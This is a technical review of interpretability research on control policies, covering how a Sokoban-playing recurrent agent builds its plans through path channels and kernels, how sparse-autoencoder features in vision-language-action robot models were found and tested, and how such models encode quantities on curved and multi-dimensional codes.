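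These examples come from boards designed to make the plan easy to see. A more systematic test used levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box and target at its entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and loses the level. The agent needed no extra thinking steps to solve at least half the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed three when the corridor was 14 squares long. This is consistent with a search that works backward from the far end a few squares at a time.

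### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues edited the plan by steering. They added the probe's direction for the label they wanted to the agent's memory at chosen squares. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the label "never" along the short route and an arrow label at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

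Edits succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases for the agent's own path and 56 to 81 per cent for box routes, depending on the layer. Edits using random directions of similar size succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, except for box routes in the third layer, where the rate was 4 per cent. Edits worked less well, especially for the agent's own path, when they did not repeatedly mark the whole short route as closed.

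A further experiment gives better evidence that the arrows contribute to planning. The researchers made 200 levels with blocked-corridor traps, and the agent solved none of them without thinking steps. In some trials, they added a single arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor entrance. This could make the agent move the nearer box out of the way and solve the level, as if it had had more time to think. The arrow did not specify what to do with the box, but the rest of the plan changed to fit it, at least when the researchers edited a suitable layer.

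These experiments show that the memory holds a plan and that the agent acts on it, but they do not show how the network extends or abandons a chain of arrows.

### The channels and kernels that build the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues answered much of this by examining the weights of another DRC, which several of them had trained for an earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They could read the plan without probes. A "box-right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

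The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. Of these, 20 map future box pushes, 10 map the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight pick out the next move, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To check the labels, the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the channels recompute their values from the latest observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

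Editing single channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along a probe's direction. Channel edits succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time for box pushes and 53.2 per cent for the agent's moves, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for probe edits. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes putting some weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

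The path channels also differ in time span, with short-term channels predicting moves up to about 10 steps ahead and long-term channels up to about 50. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel holds the later push. Until the agent makes the earlier push, that push's channel suppresses the short-term channel for the later one. The suppression then ends, and the later push moves into the short-term channel.

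The kernels that connect these channels contain the procedure. Let $R(x)$ be the activity of a box-right channel at column $x$ of one row, and $D(x)$ the activity of the box-down channel there. Leaving out the LSTM's gates and the kernels for turning corners, an idealised update is

$$R_{\text{new}}(x) = s\big(aR(x) + bR(x-1) + cR(x+1) + E(x) - dD(x)\big).$$

The function $s$ keeps the result within fixed limits, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive weights. The term $bR(x-1)$ extends a path forward: a box pushed right from column $x-1$ arrives at $x$, where the agent can push it right again. The term $cR(x+1)$ extends a path backward from a target. The board input $E(x)$ starts paths beside boxes and targets and stops them at walls. The last term makes the two directions compete.

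The network stores its plan for the current board in its memory, and its knowledge of how to plan in the rule that updates that memory. The shift by one column is a small piece of a world model because it encodes what a push does to a box. Training by reward produced this shift, even though the network was not trained to predict the next board.

### Two routes on one small board

Taufeeque and colleagues show the parts working together on a board with one box and one target, below and to the right of the box. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are the same length.

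By the second tick, the input from the board has activated squares near the box and near the target, and the beginnings of both routes are visible. Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels lengthen each straight section one square at a time. Turning kernels pass activity between the down and right channels at the corners. They are weaker than the extension kernels, so paths tend to continue straight where possible. At the target, negative input cancels activity that would otherwise spread past it.

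On the square where the box stands, the down and right channels are now almost equally active. Each strengthens itself and suppresses the other, and the down channel strengthens itself slightly more. Four ticks after both routes first appeared, the down channel dominates at that square, and the other route soon fades.

Such a small advantage can be enough to decide which route stays active. Suppose that at each tick a channel's new value is 1.2 times its old value minus 0.4 times the other channel's, with negative results set to zero. Starting from 0.52 and 0.48, the values after four ticks are about 0.34 and 0.07, and at the fifth the weaker one reaches zero. Until then, the difference grows by a factor of 1.6 per tick, so a difference of zero is an unstable fixed point, like the one at 0 in the single-unit network that stored a bit. Here, though, the researchers knew which weights caused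 the instability. When they set the connections between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The extension kernels can also remove a path. If a chain runs into a wall, the wall puts a negative value at the chain's end, and the same kernels carry that value back along it. This weakens the chain's activity until an alternative can take over. On one large board, the researchers forced the value at such a wall to be positive, and the plan went through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where a planned square had suddenly lost over half its activity next to a square with a negative value. Forcing the neighbour's value to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

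### Predicting an odd choice

Beer's account of his circle-catching agent gained support because it predicted the agent's strange mistakes. The kernel account passes a similar test. The kernels don't measure route length. On this account, short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner and the competition then suppresses the other routes, so a long route with a head start should beat a short one.

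Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route lacked two squares, the agent chose the longer one, because that route's activity was stronger on arrival. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the agent chose the shorter one. Someone who had only watched the agent play would probably have concluded, wrongly for these cases, that it prefers short routes.

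The account also helped repair a failure on boards much larger than the training boards, where activity fades after 10 to 15 squares and the two ends of a plan never meet. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve one type of level at sizes up to 40 by 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan getting stuck at that value.) This is less specific evidence for the account than the race between routes, because strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

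The researchers go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 term for a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. They point out that training penalized every step, but the path channels don't record a plan's length, so the network's internal standard differs harmlessly from the reward. Whether the network counts as an optimizer depends on how much evaluation the term requires. It rejects routes that hit walls and settles conflicts between routes, but it chooses between them by a race rather than by scoring finished plans. Either way, the practical lesson for an auditor is that a preference that looks stable in ordinary levels can reverse when the starting conditions change.

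### What the account leaves out

Neither paper gives a single figure for the share of behaviour it explains. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. When they tried to predict each channel's activity from the visible objects and the future moves, the average correlation was 0.66 for box channels, or about 44 per cent of the variance, and about 0.5 for agent channels. They regard these values as lower bounds because a linear prediction does not capture rejected routes and gradual changes.

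The tidy kernels are averages. Many individual kernels show the expected pattern, but most show a shifted or otherwise altered version. The analysis also mostly ignores the LSTM's cell state, even though setting it to its average at the start of each step reduced performance by 21 per cent. It doesn't explain why the agent sometimes alternates between boxes to save walking, or why moving the agent by one square can change its plan.

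Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions, so the account applies to more than one network. A stricter test would be to write the procedure as a separate program and count how often it chooses the same move as the network. This would nearly meet the challenge Filan set for Go.

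### What the tracing relied on

The match between the agent's memory and the board helped most in tracing the planning procedure. Each memory channel is a map of the board, so the researchers could see a route by looking at it. The same kernel applies at every square, so a few weights describe an operation for the whole board. Bush and colleagues say that such local codes are unlikely in agents that control simulated bodies through fully connected layers, where a researcher would have to probe a whole layer at once.

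Similar plans also appear in other networks, including one with no memory, where the plan develops from layer to layer. There is also preliminary evidence from a simplified version of Pac-Man. So the result doesn't depend on an LSTM or on Sokoban alone. But all these networks apply kernels to a grid, and both games are played on a grid.

The discrete board made the kernels readable. A successful push always moves a box by exactly one square, so a fixed shift can represent its effect. The effect of a torque on a robot's leg, however, depends on the leg's angle, its speed and its contact with the ground. Dividing the angles of 12 joints into only ten cells each would give $10^{12}$ postures, before counting speeds.

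The absence of a moving body also helped, because nothing in Sokoban changes while the agent stands still. The researchers could hold the observation constant and observe how the network's memory changed. Under that condition, the joint rule for world and memory reduces to the network's own update rule. The researchers needed this to measure how the plan improves with extra ticks, though not to read the kernels. A robot recovering from a push can't pause midway to compute, and its legs and the ground are involved throughout the recovery.

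The researchers also knew what a solution might look like. Computer scientists had long studied searches that start from both ends, and anyone can check whether a chain of arrows leads from a box to a target.

Recent accounts of continuous-control policies are less detailed. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) examines a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and reports that similar postures and movements recur in a nearly fixed order. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) studies the same question in several environments. Researchers could use such phases to describe a gait, as they used the directions up, down, left and right for Sokoban. But any regular gait passes through repeating phases, so finding them doesn't yet explain how the weights produce the change from one phase to the next.

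Another approach is to build a known circuit into the controller. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a simulated rat in which each limb has two groups of units, one for bending and one for stretching, that inhibit each other. Further connections coordinate the limbs. The mutual inhibition resembles the competition between the down and right channels, but the designers built it in. Such a controller is easier to interpret from the start, but it can't show whether a network trained without this wiring would develop a traceable circuit.

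## Sparse features in vision-language-action models

Researchers could trace the Sokoban agent's plan because its memory is laid out like its board. The activations of a vision-language-action model (VLA) lack such a layout and mix information about images, words and movements. Most of the network learned from images and text before it learned to control a robot. In 2026, several groups trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on VLAs to separate this mixture into features that people can name. They found features for directions of movement and for moments such as closing the gripper, but disagree about how many features are general and how many only record particular training scenes.

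### How a VLA produces movements

A VLA turns its camera images and instruction into *tokens*, vectors that each initially represent one image patch or one piece of text. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, where each token can take in information from others.

OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, outputs actions as tokens, as a language model does with text. Each action consists of seven tokens, six for moving and rotating the gripper and one for opening or closing it, and each token has 256 possible values. After the robot makes this small movement, the model generates the next action from a new image.

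π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has two parts. A vision-language model called PaliGemma, the *backbone*, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the *action expert*, reads the backbone's results and produces a *chunk*, a short sequence of future movements. It starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it in ten steps. If $A_k$ is the draft after $k$ steps and $c$ is the information from the backbone, then

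$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \tfrac{1}{10}\, v(A_k, k, c),$$

where $v$ is the action expert's estimate of how the draft should change. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, ran π0.5 in simulation with chunks of 50 time steps. The robot carried out the first five, and the model then made a new chunk from a new image.

Like many VLAs, neither model carries a hidden state from one image to the next, so each action depends only on the current observation. After grasping a bowl, the robot carries it to the plate because the next image shows the bowl in the gripper. Much of the order in its behaviour therefore comes from the closed loop between actions and images. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with slightly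 inaccurate copies, and the robot typically slowed almost to a halt. The loop then kept it there, because the robot was barely moving, so each new image looked like the last and the model again produced almost no movement.

### Early steering and probing

Researchers had steered VLAs before they trained SAEs on them. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the feed-forward blocks inside each transformer layer. The output of such a block is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

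$$\sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i,$$

where the weights $a_i$ depend on the input $x$. The backbone of a VLA still has the vocabulary of a language model, so each $v_i$ can be compared with the vectors for words. Häon and colleagues grouped the directions that lay close to words such as "faster" and "slower" or "higher" and "lower", and then changed the corresponding weights while the robot was running. They report that this altered the behaviour of OpenVLA and of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in simulation and on a physical arm.

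The method may not extend far beyond speed and height. Jin and colleagues tried it on a robot arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. They chose six steering directions for each colour and kept the instruction neutral. Over ten runs per condition, steering did not consistently move the arm towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

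Swann and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) used probes to decode object positions and actions from OpenVLA, with over 90 per cent accuracy in most layers. Molinari and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), probed for changes in the scene. They represented each state of the scene as a vector, subtracted each vector from the next, and tested whether a probe could recover the difference from OpenVLA's activations.

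A successful probe of this kind is suggestive evidence of a world model, but the next state also depends on what the robot is about to do. If the activations encode a planned move to the left, a probe can predict that the gripper will be further left even if the model has predicted nothing about the world. A harder test would compare the same movement in scenes where its effects differ, such as pushing a free cup and pushing one stuck to the table.

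### Are most features memorized?

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5. One version was fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, and the other on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots. At each time step, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a layer and gave the SAE only the average.

They call a feature *general* if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and *memorized* if it responds to one episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand and fitted a classifier to four statistics: the share $c$ of episodes in which the feature is ever active, how often it switches on in those episodes ($\bar o$), how strongly it peaks ($\bar a$), and what fraction of the episode it typically stays on ($\bar\ell$). For LIBERO, the result was

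$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

The classifier labelled only 42 of OpenVLA's 9,389 features (0.45 per cent) as general, compared with 2.6 per cent for π0.5 trained on LIBERO and 10.8 per cent for π0.5 trained on DROID. More varied training was associated with a larger share of general features. Memorized features can still be easy to interpret. People could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features, many of which presumably represented a particular scene.

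The general features correspond to recognisable stages of a task. One switches on when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down. Another is active while the robot carries the object, and grows stronger as the object nears its destination. A third is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When Swann and colleagues added this third feature's direction to the activations throughout a run, the robot hovered above the object without picking it up. Adding the carrying feature made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case knocking a basket aside. They tried each feature on three tasks. They report that many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects.

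The percentages are less reliable than these examples. Swann and colleagues describe a LIBERO feature that is active at the start of 73 per cent of episodes, whatever the scene or task, and probably represents the robot's resting position. It is general by their own definition, but because it activates only once per episode, the formula gives it a probability of about 0.27 of being general. Even if it activated in every episode, that probability would rise only to 0.37. The classifier therefore tends to misclassify features for events that happen once per episode as memories of a scene. On DROID, it also failed to identify a feature for grasping lids of metal, glass, paper and plastic as general, because few of the episodes involve lids.

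The classifier's perfect score on the 30 labelled LIBERO features does not rule out such errors, because the researchers left ambiguous features out of the labelling. They also applied the classifier to OpenVLA, although the labelled features all came from a single layer of π0.5. Their appendix names an OpenVLA model trained on one group of LIBERO tasks but describes recordings from a different group as matching its training. Swann and colleagues recommend comparing the percentages with one another rather than taking each at face value. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), other researchers combine the four statistics with three further measures to compare VLAs with models that also predict the future.

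### Naming features by a fixed rule

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the scarcity of general features to the method, specifically to averaging over tokens and naming features by hand.

The first objection has some merit. In π0.5's backbone, about 770 of the roughly 790 tokens come from images, so a feature with a strength of 1 in only one word token has an average strength of about 0.0013. For OpenVLA, Swann and colleagues also recorded only the input tokens, while Ahmed and colleagues included the positions where the model writes its actions. Jin and colleagues cite separate tests in which a VLA's actions were preserved only when each token was processed individually. But when Swann and colleagues kept the word tokens separate while still averaging each image, the features were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer looked general.

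The second objection, Ahmed and colleagues' claim that nobody tested the hand-chosen names on other episodes, fits less well because the labelling procedure included looking at held-out episodes. The objection also concerns only the 30 labels, since the classification into general and memorized doesn't use names.

Ahmed and colleagues' alternative begins with a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others a decision, such as "gripper closes next" or "arm moves down next". Let $F$ be the set of recorded token vectors on which a feature is active above a chosen level, and $X$ the set on which a concept is true. Then

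$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|X|}.$$

A feature can be named after a concept only if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature is active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one with the highest recall. The name must then pass the same thresholds on episodes not used to choose it. The feature must also be active in at least five of these episodes, with no single episode supplying more than half of the cases.

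The precision threshold is much higher than the recall threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the vectors come from moments just before the gripper closes, and a feature is active on 60 vectors, 57 of them among the 1,000. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.057, so it is named "gripper closes next" although it misses 94 per cent of the closures. Such a feature may respond only to closing on a certain object from a certain side. The name is usually correct when the feature is active, but it may be much broader than what the feature tracks.

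On OpenVLA, the names given to SAE features stayed accurate for both states and decisions on held-out starting positions and on a task new to the method. No individual neurons, random directions or features from an untrained copy of the model had names that stayed accurate. On π0.5 in simulation, SAE features covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single coordinates of the activations. This is good evidence that SAEs separate something that the model's own units mix together.

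In each OpenVLA dictionary of 16,384 features, between 28 and 59 features kept a name on new starting positions. That is at most 0.36 per cent, so the result does not show that most features are general. Swann and colleagues found a similarly low 0.45 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. A general feature gets no name if its concept is not on the list, and a feature with a valid name may cover only a small part of the concept. The proportion of general features is therefore still disputed, though both groups have found some features that apply across episodes.

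### Moving the arm with one feature

To test whether the policy uses the named features, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout a run of OpenVLA. They tested 14 motion concepts, covering seven motions in three groups of tasks. In 12 of the 14 cases, the share of steps moving in the named direction rose from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Within 20 steps, the arm was typically 5 to 22 cm from where it would otherwise have been. Random directions and other features at comparable strength had almost no effect. In the two weaker cases, both for moving down, holding one feature raised the share only to 0.68 and 0.54.

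This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. However, when no feature's name had held up for a motion, the researchers used the feature that agreed best with that motion. A direction fitted to labelled examples of each motion worked about as well, raising the share to between 0.95 and 1.00. The SAE's advantage is that it found its directions without labels.

On π0.5, holding a feature moved the arm the wrong way. Holding the feature labelled as movement along $+x$ lowered the share of steps with that movement from 0.36 to 0.06. Holding another feature, whose association with $-x$ was too weak to justify that label, raised that share to 1.00, and the robot then failed every attempt at the task. Directions from ordinary supervised probes also pointed against the direction that would produce the movement, so the problem was not specific to SAEs. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that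 it lies in how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

The refinement process may explain this. Suppose the right value for one movement is 1, and halfway through refinement the draft has reached 0.4. The action expert has half the time left to cover the remaining 0.6, so the right rate of change is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$. If a feature tracks the draft and an edit makes the draft look like 1.5, the expert computes $(1 - 1.5)/0.5 = -1$ and pushes the other way. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that 57 to 59 per cent of the variance in the action expert's activations at the last step came from a copy of the action it was writing. That fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Whatever the cause, turning up a feature that reliably predicts a movement can produce the opposite movement.

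### Features tied to events

To find features tied to what the robot was doing, Jin and colleagues first reduced each gripper path to the fewest points that still matched it closely when joined by straight lines. These points tend to fall at transitions such as a grasp or a release. They grouped similar points from different runs of a task into events, and looked for features that spike, switch on or switch off at those events. They then set one feature at a time to zero and measured how often the robot succeeded.

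This selection worked well on OpenVLA. Removing one of the top five event features reduced success from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent on average, whereas removing one of the most active features reduced it only to about 64 per cent, and removing a random feature made no difference. In π0.5's backbone, removing single features had little effect. In its action expert, removing any highly ranked feature usually reduced success to nearly zero, whether or not the feature was chosen for its link to events, so the collapse is weak evidence of what each feature does.

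One of their tests bears on the dispute over memorization. They chose features for events in one task and suppressed them both in that task and in another. On OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other, and the result for π0.5's action expert was similar. If these features had each stored a single task, suppressing them should have lowered success much less in the other task. The features are far from a random sample, though, so the test doesn't show how common shared features are.

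Jin and colleagues also measured movement in centimetres, which reveals effects that success rates miss. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and another feature raised the lift by 7.2 cm in a different task. Every attempt still succeeded. They highlighted these two of the 12 features they tried, so the figures probably overstate what a typical feature can do. In a further test of another feature from 30 new starting positions, the gain was only 0.9 cm (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 1.5 cm). On OpenVLA, removing event features shifted the gripper's path by 5.4 cm more than removing random ones.

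They caution that such results "do not establish that the feature alone produces its assigned behavior." To test this, they gave the robot an unrelated instruction that called for no manipulation. Amplifying the feature from the 30-position test then did not make the robot lift the bowl any higher. The feature could adjust a lift already under way but couldn't start one. Even with the unrelated instruction, the unedited policy put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 runs, which suggests that the familiar scene was enough to trigger the behaviour.

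SAE features may also be less distinctive in their influence than these effects suggest. Jin and colleagues compared edits of equal size to π0.5's action expert. Suppressing the chosen SAE feature reduced success from 99 to 77 per cent, while suppressing a direction from principal component analysis, a much simpler method, reduced it to 79.5 per cent, and suppressing a random direction reduced it to 89 per cent.

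### Does a list of names amount to the skill?

What these studies have found are mostly names for moments in a task and for directions of movement. In Ahmed and colleagues' work, the names come from a list that the researchers wrote beforehand, so the method can't discover a concept that nobody thought of. (Nor does it look for quantities that need several directions at once, such as a position on a circle.)

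Even a complete set of these names would leave out most of each action. OpenVLA chooses seven tokens with 256 possible values each, which takes up to 56 bits. The decision concepts give only the sign of each of six motions and whether the gripper opens or closes, or about 7 bits. Signs can still be enough to guide a robot in a closed loop, because it can use each new image to correct its last step. A robot that always moves 1 cm towards the bowl, for example, will end up within 1 cm of it. The skill then lies in choosing the right sign from each image. A feature named "arm moves down next" identifies the result of that choice but doesn't explain how the network made it. In the Sokoban network, labelling the channels was also only a first step, and the explanation came from the kernels that connected them. None of these three SAE studies traces such connections in a VLA.

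Jin and colleagues also tested whether an SAE's whole dictionary, including unnamed features, preserves the information the policy needs. They ran the robot with one layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. On π0.5, success stayed above 95 per cent. On OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet the robot never succeeded. Small errors can change which of the 256 values the model selects, and the resulting mistakes accumulate as the robot moves. A dictionary can therefore capture nearly all the variance and still lose information the skill depends on. Where the replacement works, it shows that the features carry enough information for the remaining layers, but those layers still have to turn it into movement.

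The dictionary may miss some of what the policy has learned. On the physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that every activation vector contained the same large offset, which made up 88 to 95 per cent of its length. They subtracted the offset before training the SAE because no setting gave a usable dictionary otherwise. The offset may be unrelated to the skill, but it could partly reflect something that stayed constant in the recordings, such as the weight of the arm.

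The most practical test of the names so far has been using them to detect and explain failures. Ahmed and colleagues trained a monitor on how long and how often the named features are active, and measured its performance by the AUROC, the probability that a random failed episode gets a higher alarm score than a random successful one. For π0.5 in simulation, this monitor reached 0.991 and one that used the full activations reached 0.988, too small a difference to separate them with 77 failures and 88 successes. The monitor that used named features gave fewer false alarms (3 against 6 per cent) and typically reacted after 10 steps instead of 25. On the physical robot, the results for the main versions of both monitors were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

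The names let the monitor report more than a score. If the feature for closing the gripper becomes active while the one for being near the bowl stays off, the monitor can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. Such reports would be useful to an operator, but they are often wrong. A language model that turned the monitor's record into a short diagnosis identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA and in about a third of cases on π0.5. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the language model was not the main problem. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages of a task that distinguish one type of failure from another.

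## Curved and multi-dimensional codes in robot policies

Each feature in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction, which suits a yes-or-no fact such as whether the gripper is closed. But movement mostly involves positions, angles and distances, which vary continuously and often in several dimensions. A network may store such a quantity along a curve or across several directions, so that no single direction represents it. Two studies from October 2026 found codes of this kind in VLAs for several quantities. The clearest example of a code that doesn't give each item its own direction comes from a much smaller network.

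### Storing a sequence by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. During repetition, each symbol a network produced became its next input. Even networks with 48 or 64 units repeated at least 95 per cent of the sequences perfectly.

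A network could store a sequence by reserving separate directions in its memory for each position. To test this, the researchers ran a network on two sequences and copied only the values along the directions assigned to certain positions from one memory into the other. In networks with 1,024 units, the symbols at those positions changed as expected and the rest stayed the same. This never worked in the networks with 48 or 64 units.

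The small networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs, and mark its position by size. If $e(i)$ is the vector for symbol $i$, the memory after a sequence is roughly

$$h \approx s_1 e(i_1) + s_2 e(i_2) + \dots + s_L e(i_L), \qquad s_1 > s_2 > \dots > s_L.$$

The decimal number 3.72 stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 in a similar way. The first digit is easy to estimate because it contributes most to the value. The second cycles repeatedly from 0 to 9 as the number rises, so a straight line can't predict it until the 3 is subtracted. The network does the same subtraction when it produces the first symbol, receives it back as input and removes it from the memory, which leaves the second symbol as the largest.

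Probes that tried to read the whole sequence from the memory at once failed, including nonlinear ones. But Csordás and colleagues could replace a symbol by adding the difference between the new and old vectors, scaled for its position. This worked 83 per cent of the time with 48 units and 87 per cent with 64. That result alone does not prove that the network stores position by size, because the same edit worked 94 per cent of the time in the largest networks, which reserve separate directions. For the small networks, the evidence also includes the failure of the first test and the behaviour of the network's gates, which let in less and less of each new symbol and so produce the shrinking sizes.

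Networks of the same size that did not receive their own output as input stored the sequence in separate directions, so this feedback seems to make the layered code possible. Csordás and colleagues call the code an "onion" and say it only suits items that the network retrieves in a fixed order. They don't know whether networks trained on more realistic tasks use it. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) tested the idea on sequences of speech sounds. The sizes shrank with position, as in an onion, but the directions also rotated, so a spiral fitted better, especially from the fourth sound onward.

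### Concepts that lie on curves

Curved codes also occur in large networks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues examined Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters. They found a bowl-shaped surface for colours, in addition to the already known loop for the days of the week. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output also changed gradually, so the curve affects what the model does. They call such curves *manifolds*, the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, but say it is still an open question whether they meet the strict definition.

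An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. A small, fixed group of features can span the plane in which the circle lies, with their strengths changing together as the angle changes. Or each feature can cover its own stretch of the circle, which Bhalla and colleagues call *tiling*. The five types of SAE they trained on Llama did something in between, using overlapping features, far more of them than the number of dimensions required. Among the features for calendar years, some became active once every ten years, according to the last digit, and others followed the decade. Together the features preserved the curve, but nobody could have seen it by inspecting them one at a time.

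Tiling also causes problems for steering. Suppose a quantity is encoded on a circle of radius 1, the current state is $(0, 1)$, and a feature points along $(1, 0)$. Adding the feature once gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre, and adding it twice gives $(2, 1)$, which is 2.24 from the centre. The angle changes as intended, but the network never produces activations so far from the circle, and its response to them is hard to predict. Bhalla and colleagues think this is one reason steering with single features is often weak or erratic. Tiling could also make some VLA features look memorized when each one covers a short stretch of a general code.

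### What can be read and what shape it has

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates two questions that probing studies often run together. One is whether a quantity can be read from the activations. The other is what shape its values trace, which the paper calls the quantity's *realized geometry*. To find the shape, a researcher varies one quantity $z$, keeps everything else fixed at $c$, and records the average activation $a$ for each value $v$:

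$$\varphi(v; c) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,a \mid z = v,\ \text{everything else} = c\,].$$

The paper's example is a helix, $\varphi(t) = (t, \cos t, \sin t)$. A linear probe can read $t$ perfectly from the first coordinate, so its accuracy doesn't show that the values lie on a helix. Steering along the probe's direction produces the wrong state because it changes only the first coordinate. At $t = 0$ the state is $(0, 1, 0)$. Adding $\pi$ to the first coordinate gives $(\pi, 1, 0)$, which the probe reads as $t = \pi$, but the correct state for $t = \pi$ is $(\pi, -1, 0)$. Any later layer that uses the second coordinate still receives the old value.

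The researchers applied this approach mainly to MolmoBot, a VLA trained in simulation. Its vision-language part receives the instruction and images from two cameras, usually the current image and one from eight steps earlier. The joint angles go only to the action expert, which also uses the vision-language part's activations. In the simulator, the researchers could move objects and set joints freely, so they could change one quantity at a time.

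Some quantities were encoded with little curvature. Three directions were enough to encode the positions of the gripper and the target object, and adding more did not improve the probes. Straight paths through the room stayed nearly straight in the activations. On new scenes, the probes explained 92 per cent of the variance in the gripper's position and 75 per cent in the target's. The target figure is partly inflated because table height differs between scenes, so a probe can do well by distinguishing between scenes. Within single scenes, the figure for the target was 57 per cent.

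### Two codes for one distance

A robot needs the distance from gripper to target at two scales, because an error of 3 cm can ruin a grasp but hardly matters when the target is half a metre away. The researchers therefore fitted one set of linear probes on distances below 15 cm and another on distances from 15 to 70 cm, although distance is a single number and one direction ought to be enough to encode it.

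They then erased the direction the far-range probe used, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated the process. After 32 rounds, $R^2$ had fallen from 0.84 to near zero for far distances but was still 0.71 for near distances. Erasing near-range directions had the opposite effect. MolmoBot therefore represents near and far distances in largely separate directions.

The angle between the near and far probes is weaker evidence. Their cosine was 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But two probes for the *same* range, fitted on different houses, had a cosine of only about 0.18, so much of the disagreement comes from noisy fits. The fitting procedure is not the sole cause, because in a control using artificial activations that stored distance along one direction, the near and far probes had a cosine of 0.92.

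A single probe for distance in metres did badly on the near range. An auditor who relied on it might conclude that the policy loses track of the target just before the grasp, even though the information is in other directions. The researchers erased directions only from recorded activations and did not run the policy without them, so it is still unknown whether the fine code guides the grasp. They suggest that limited numerical precision forces the network to use two codes, but they did not test this.

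The same split appeared in π0.5 and a third VLA, MolmoAct2, on recordings from real robots. Those recordings don't include the target's position, so the researchers used the distance to where the gripper later closed. They also scored how closely the three models' codes matched, but they acknowledge that part of the agreement is built in because they fitted each model's coordinates to the same labels.

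### Editing a belief or a command

MolmoBot's wrist joint can turn 172.8 degrees in either direction. The hand's orientations at the two extremes differ by only about 14 degrees, so a code for orientation would naturally form a closed circle. In an experiment that turned the joint through its whole range and kept the others fixed, the action expert's activations traced an open arc whose ends were far apart.

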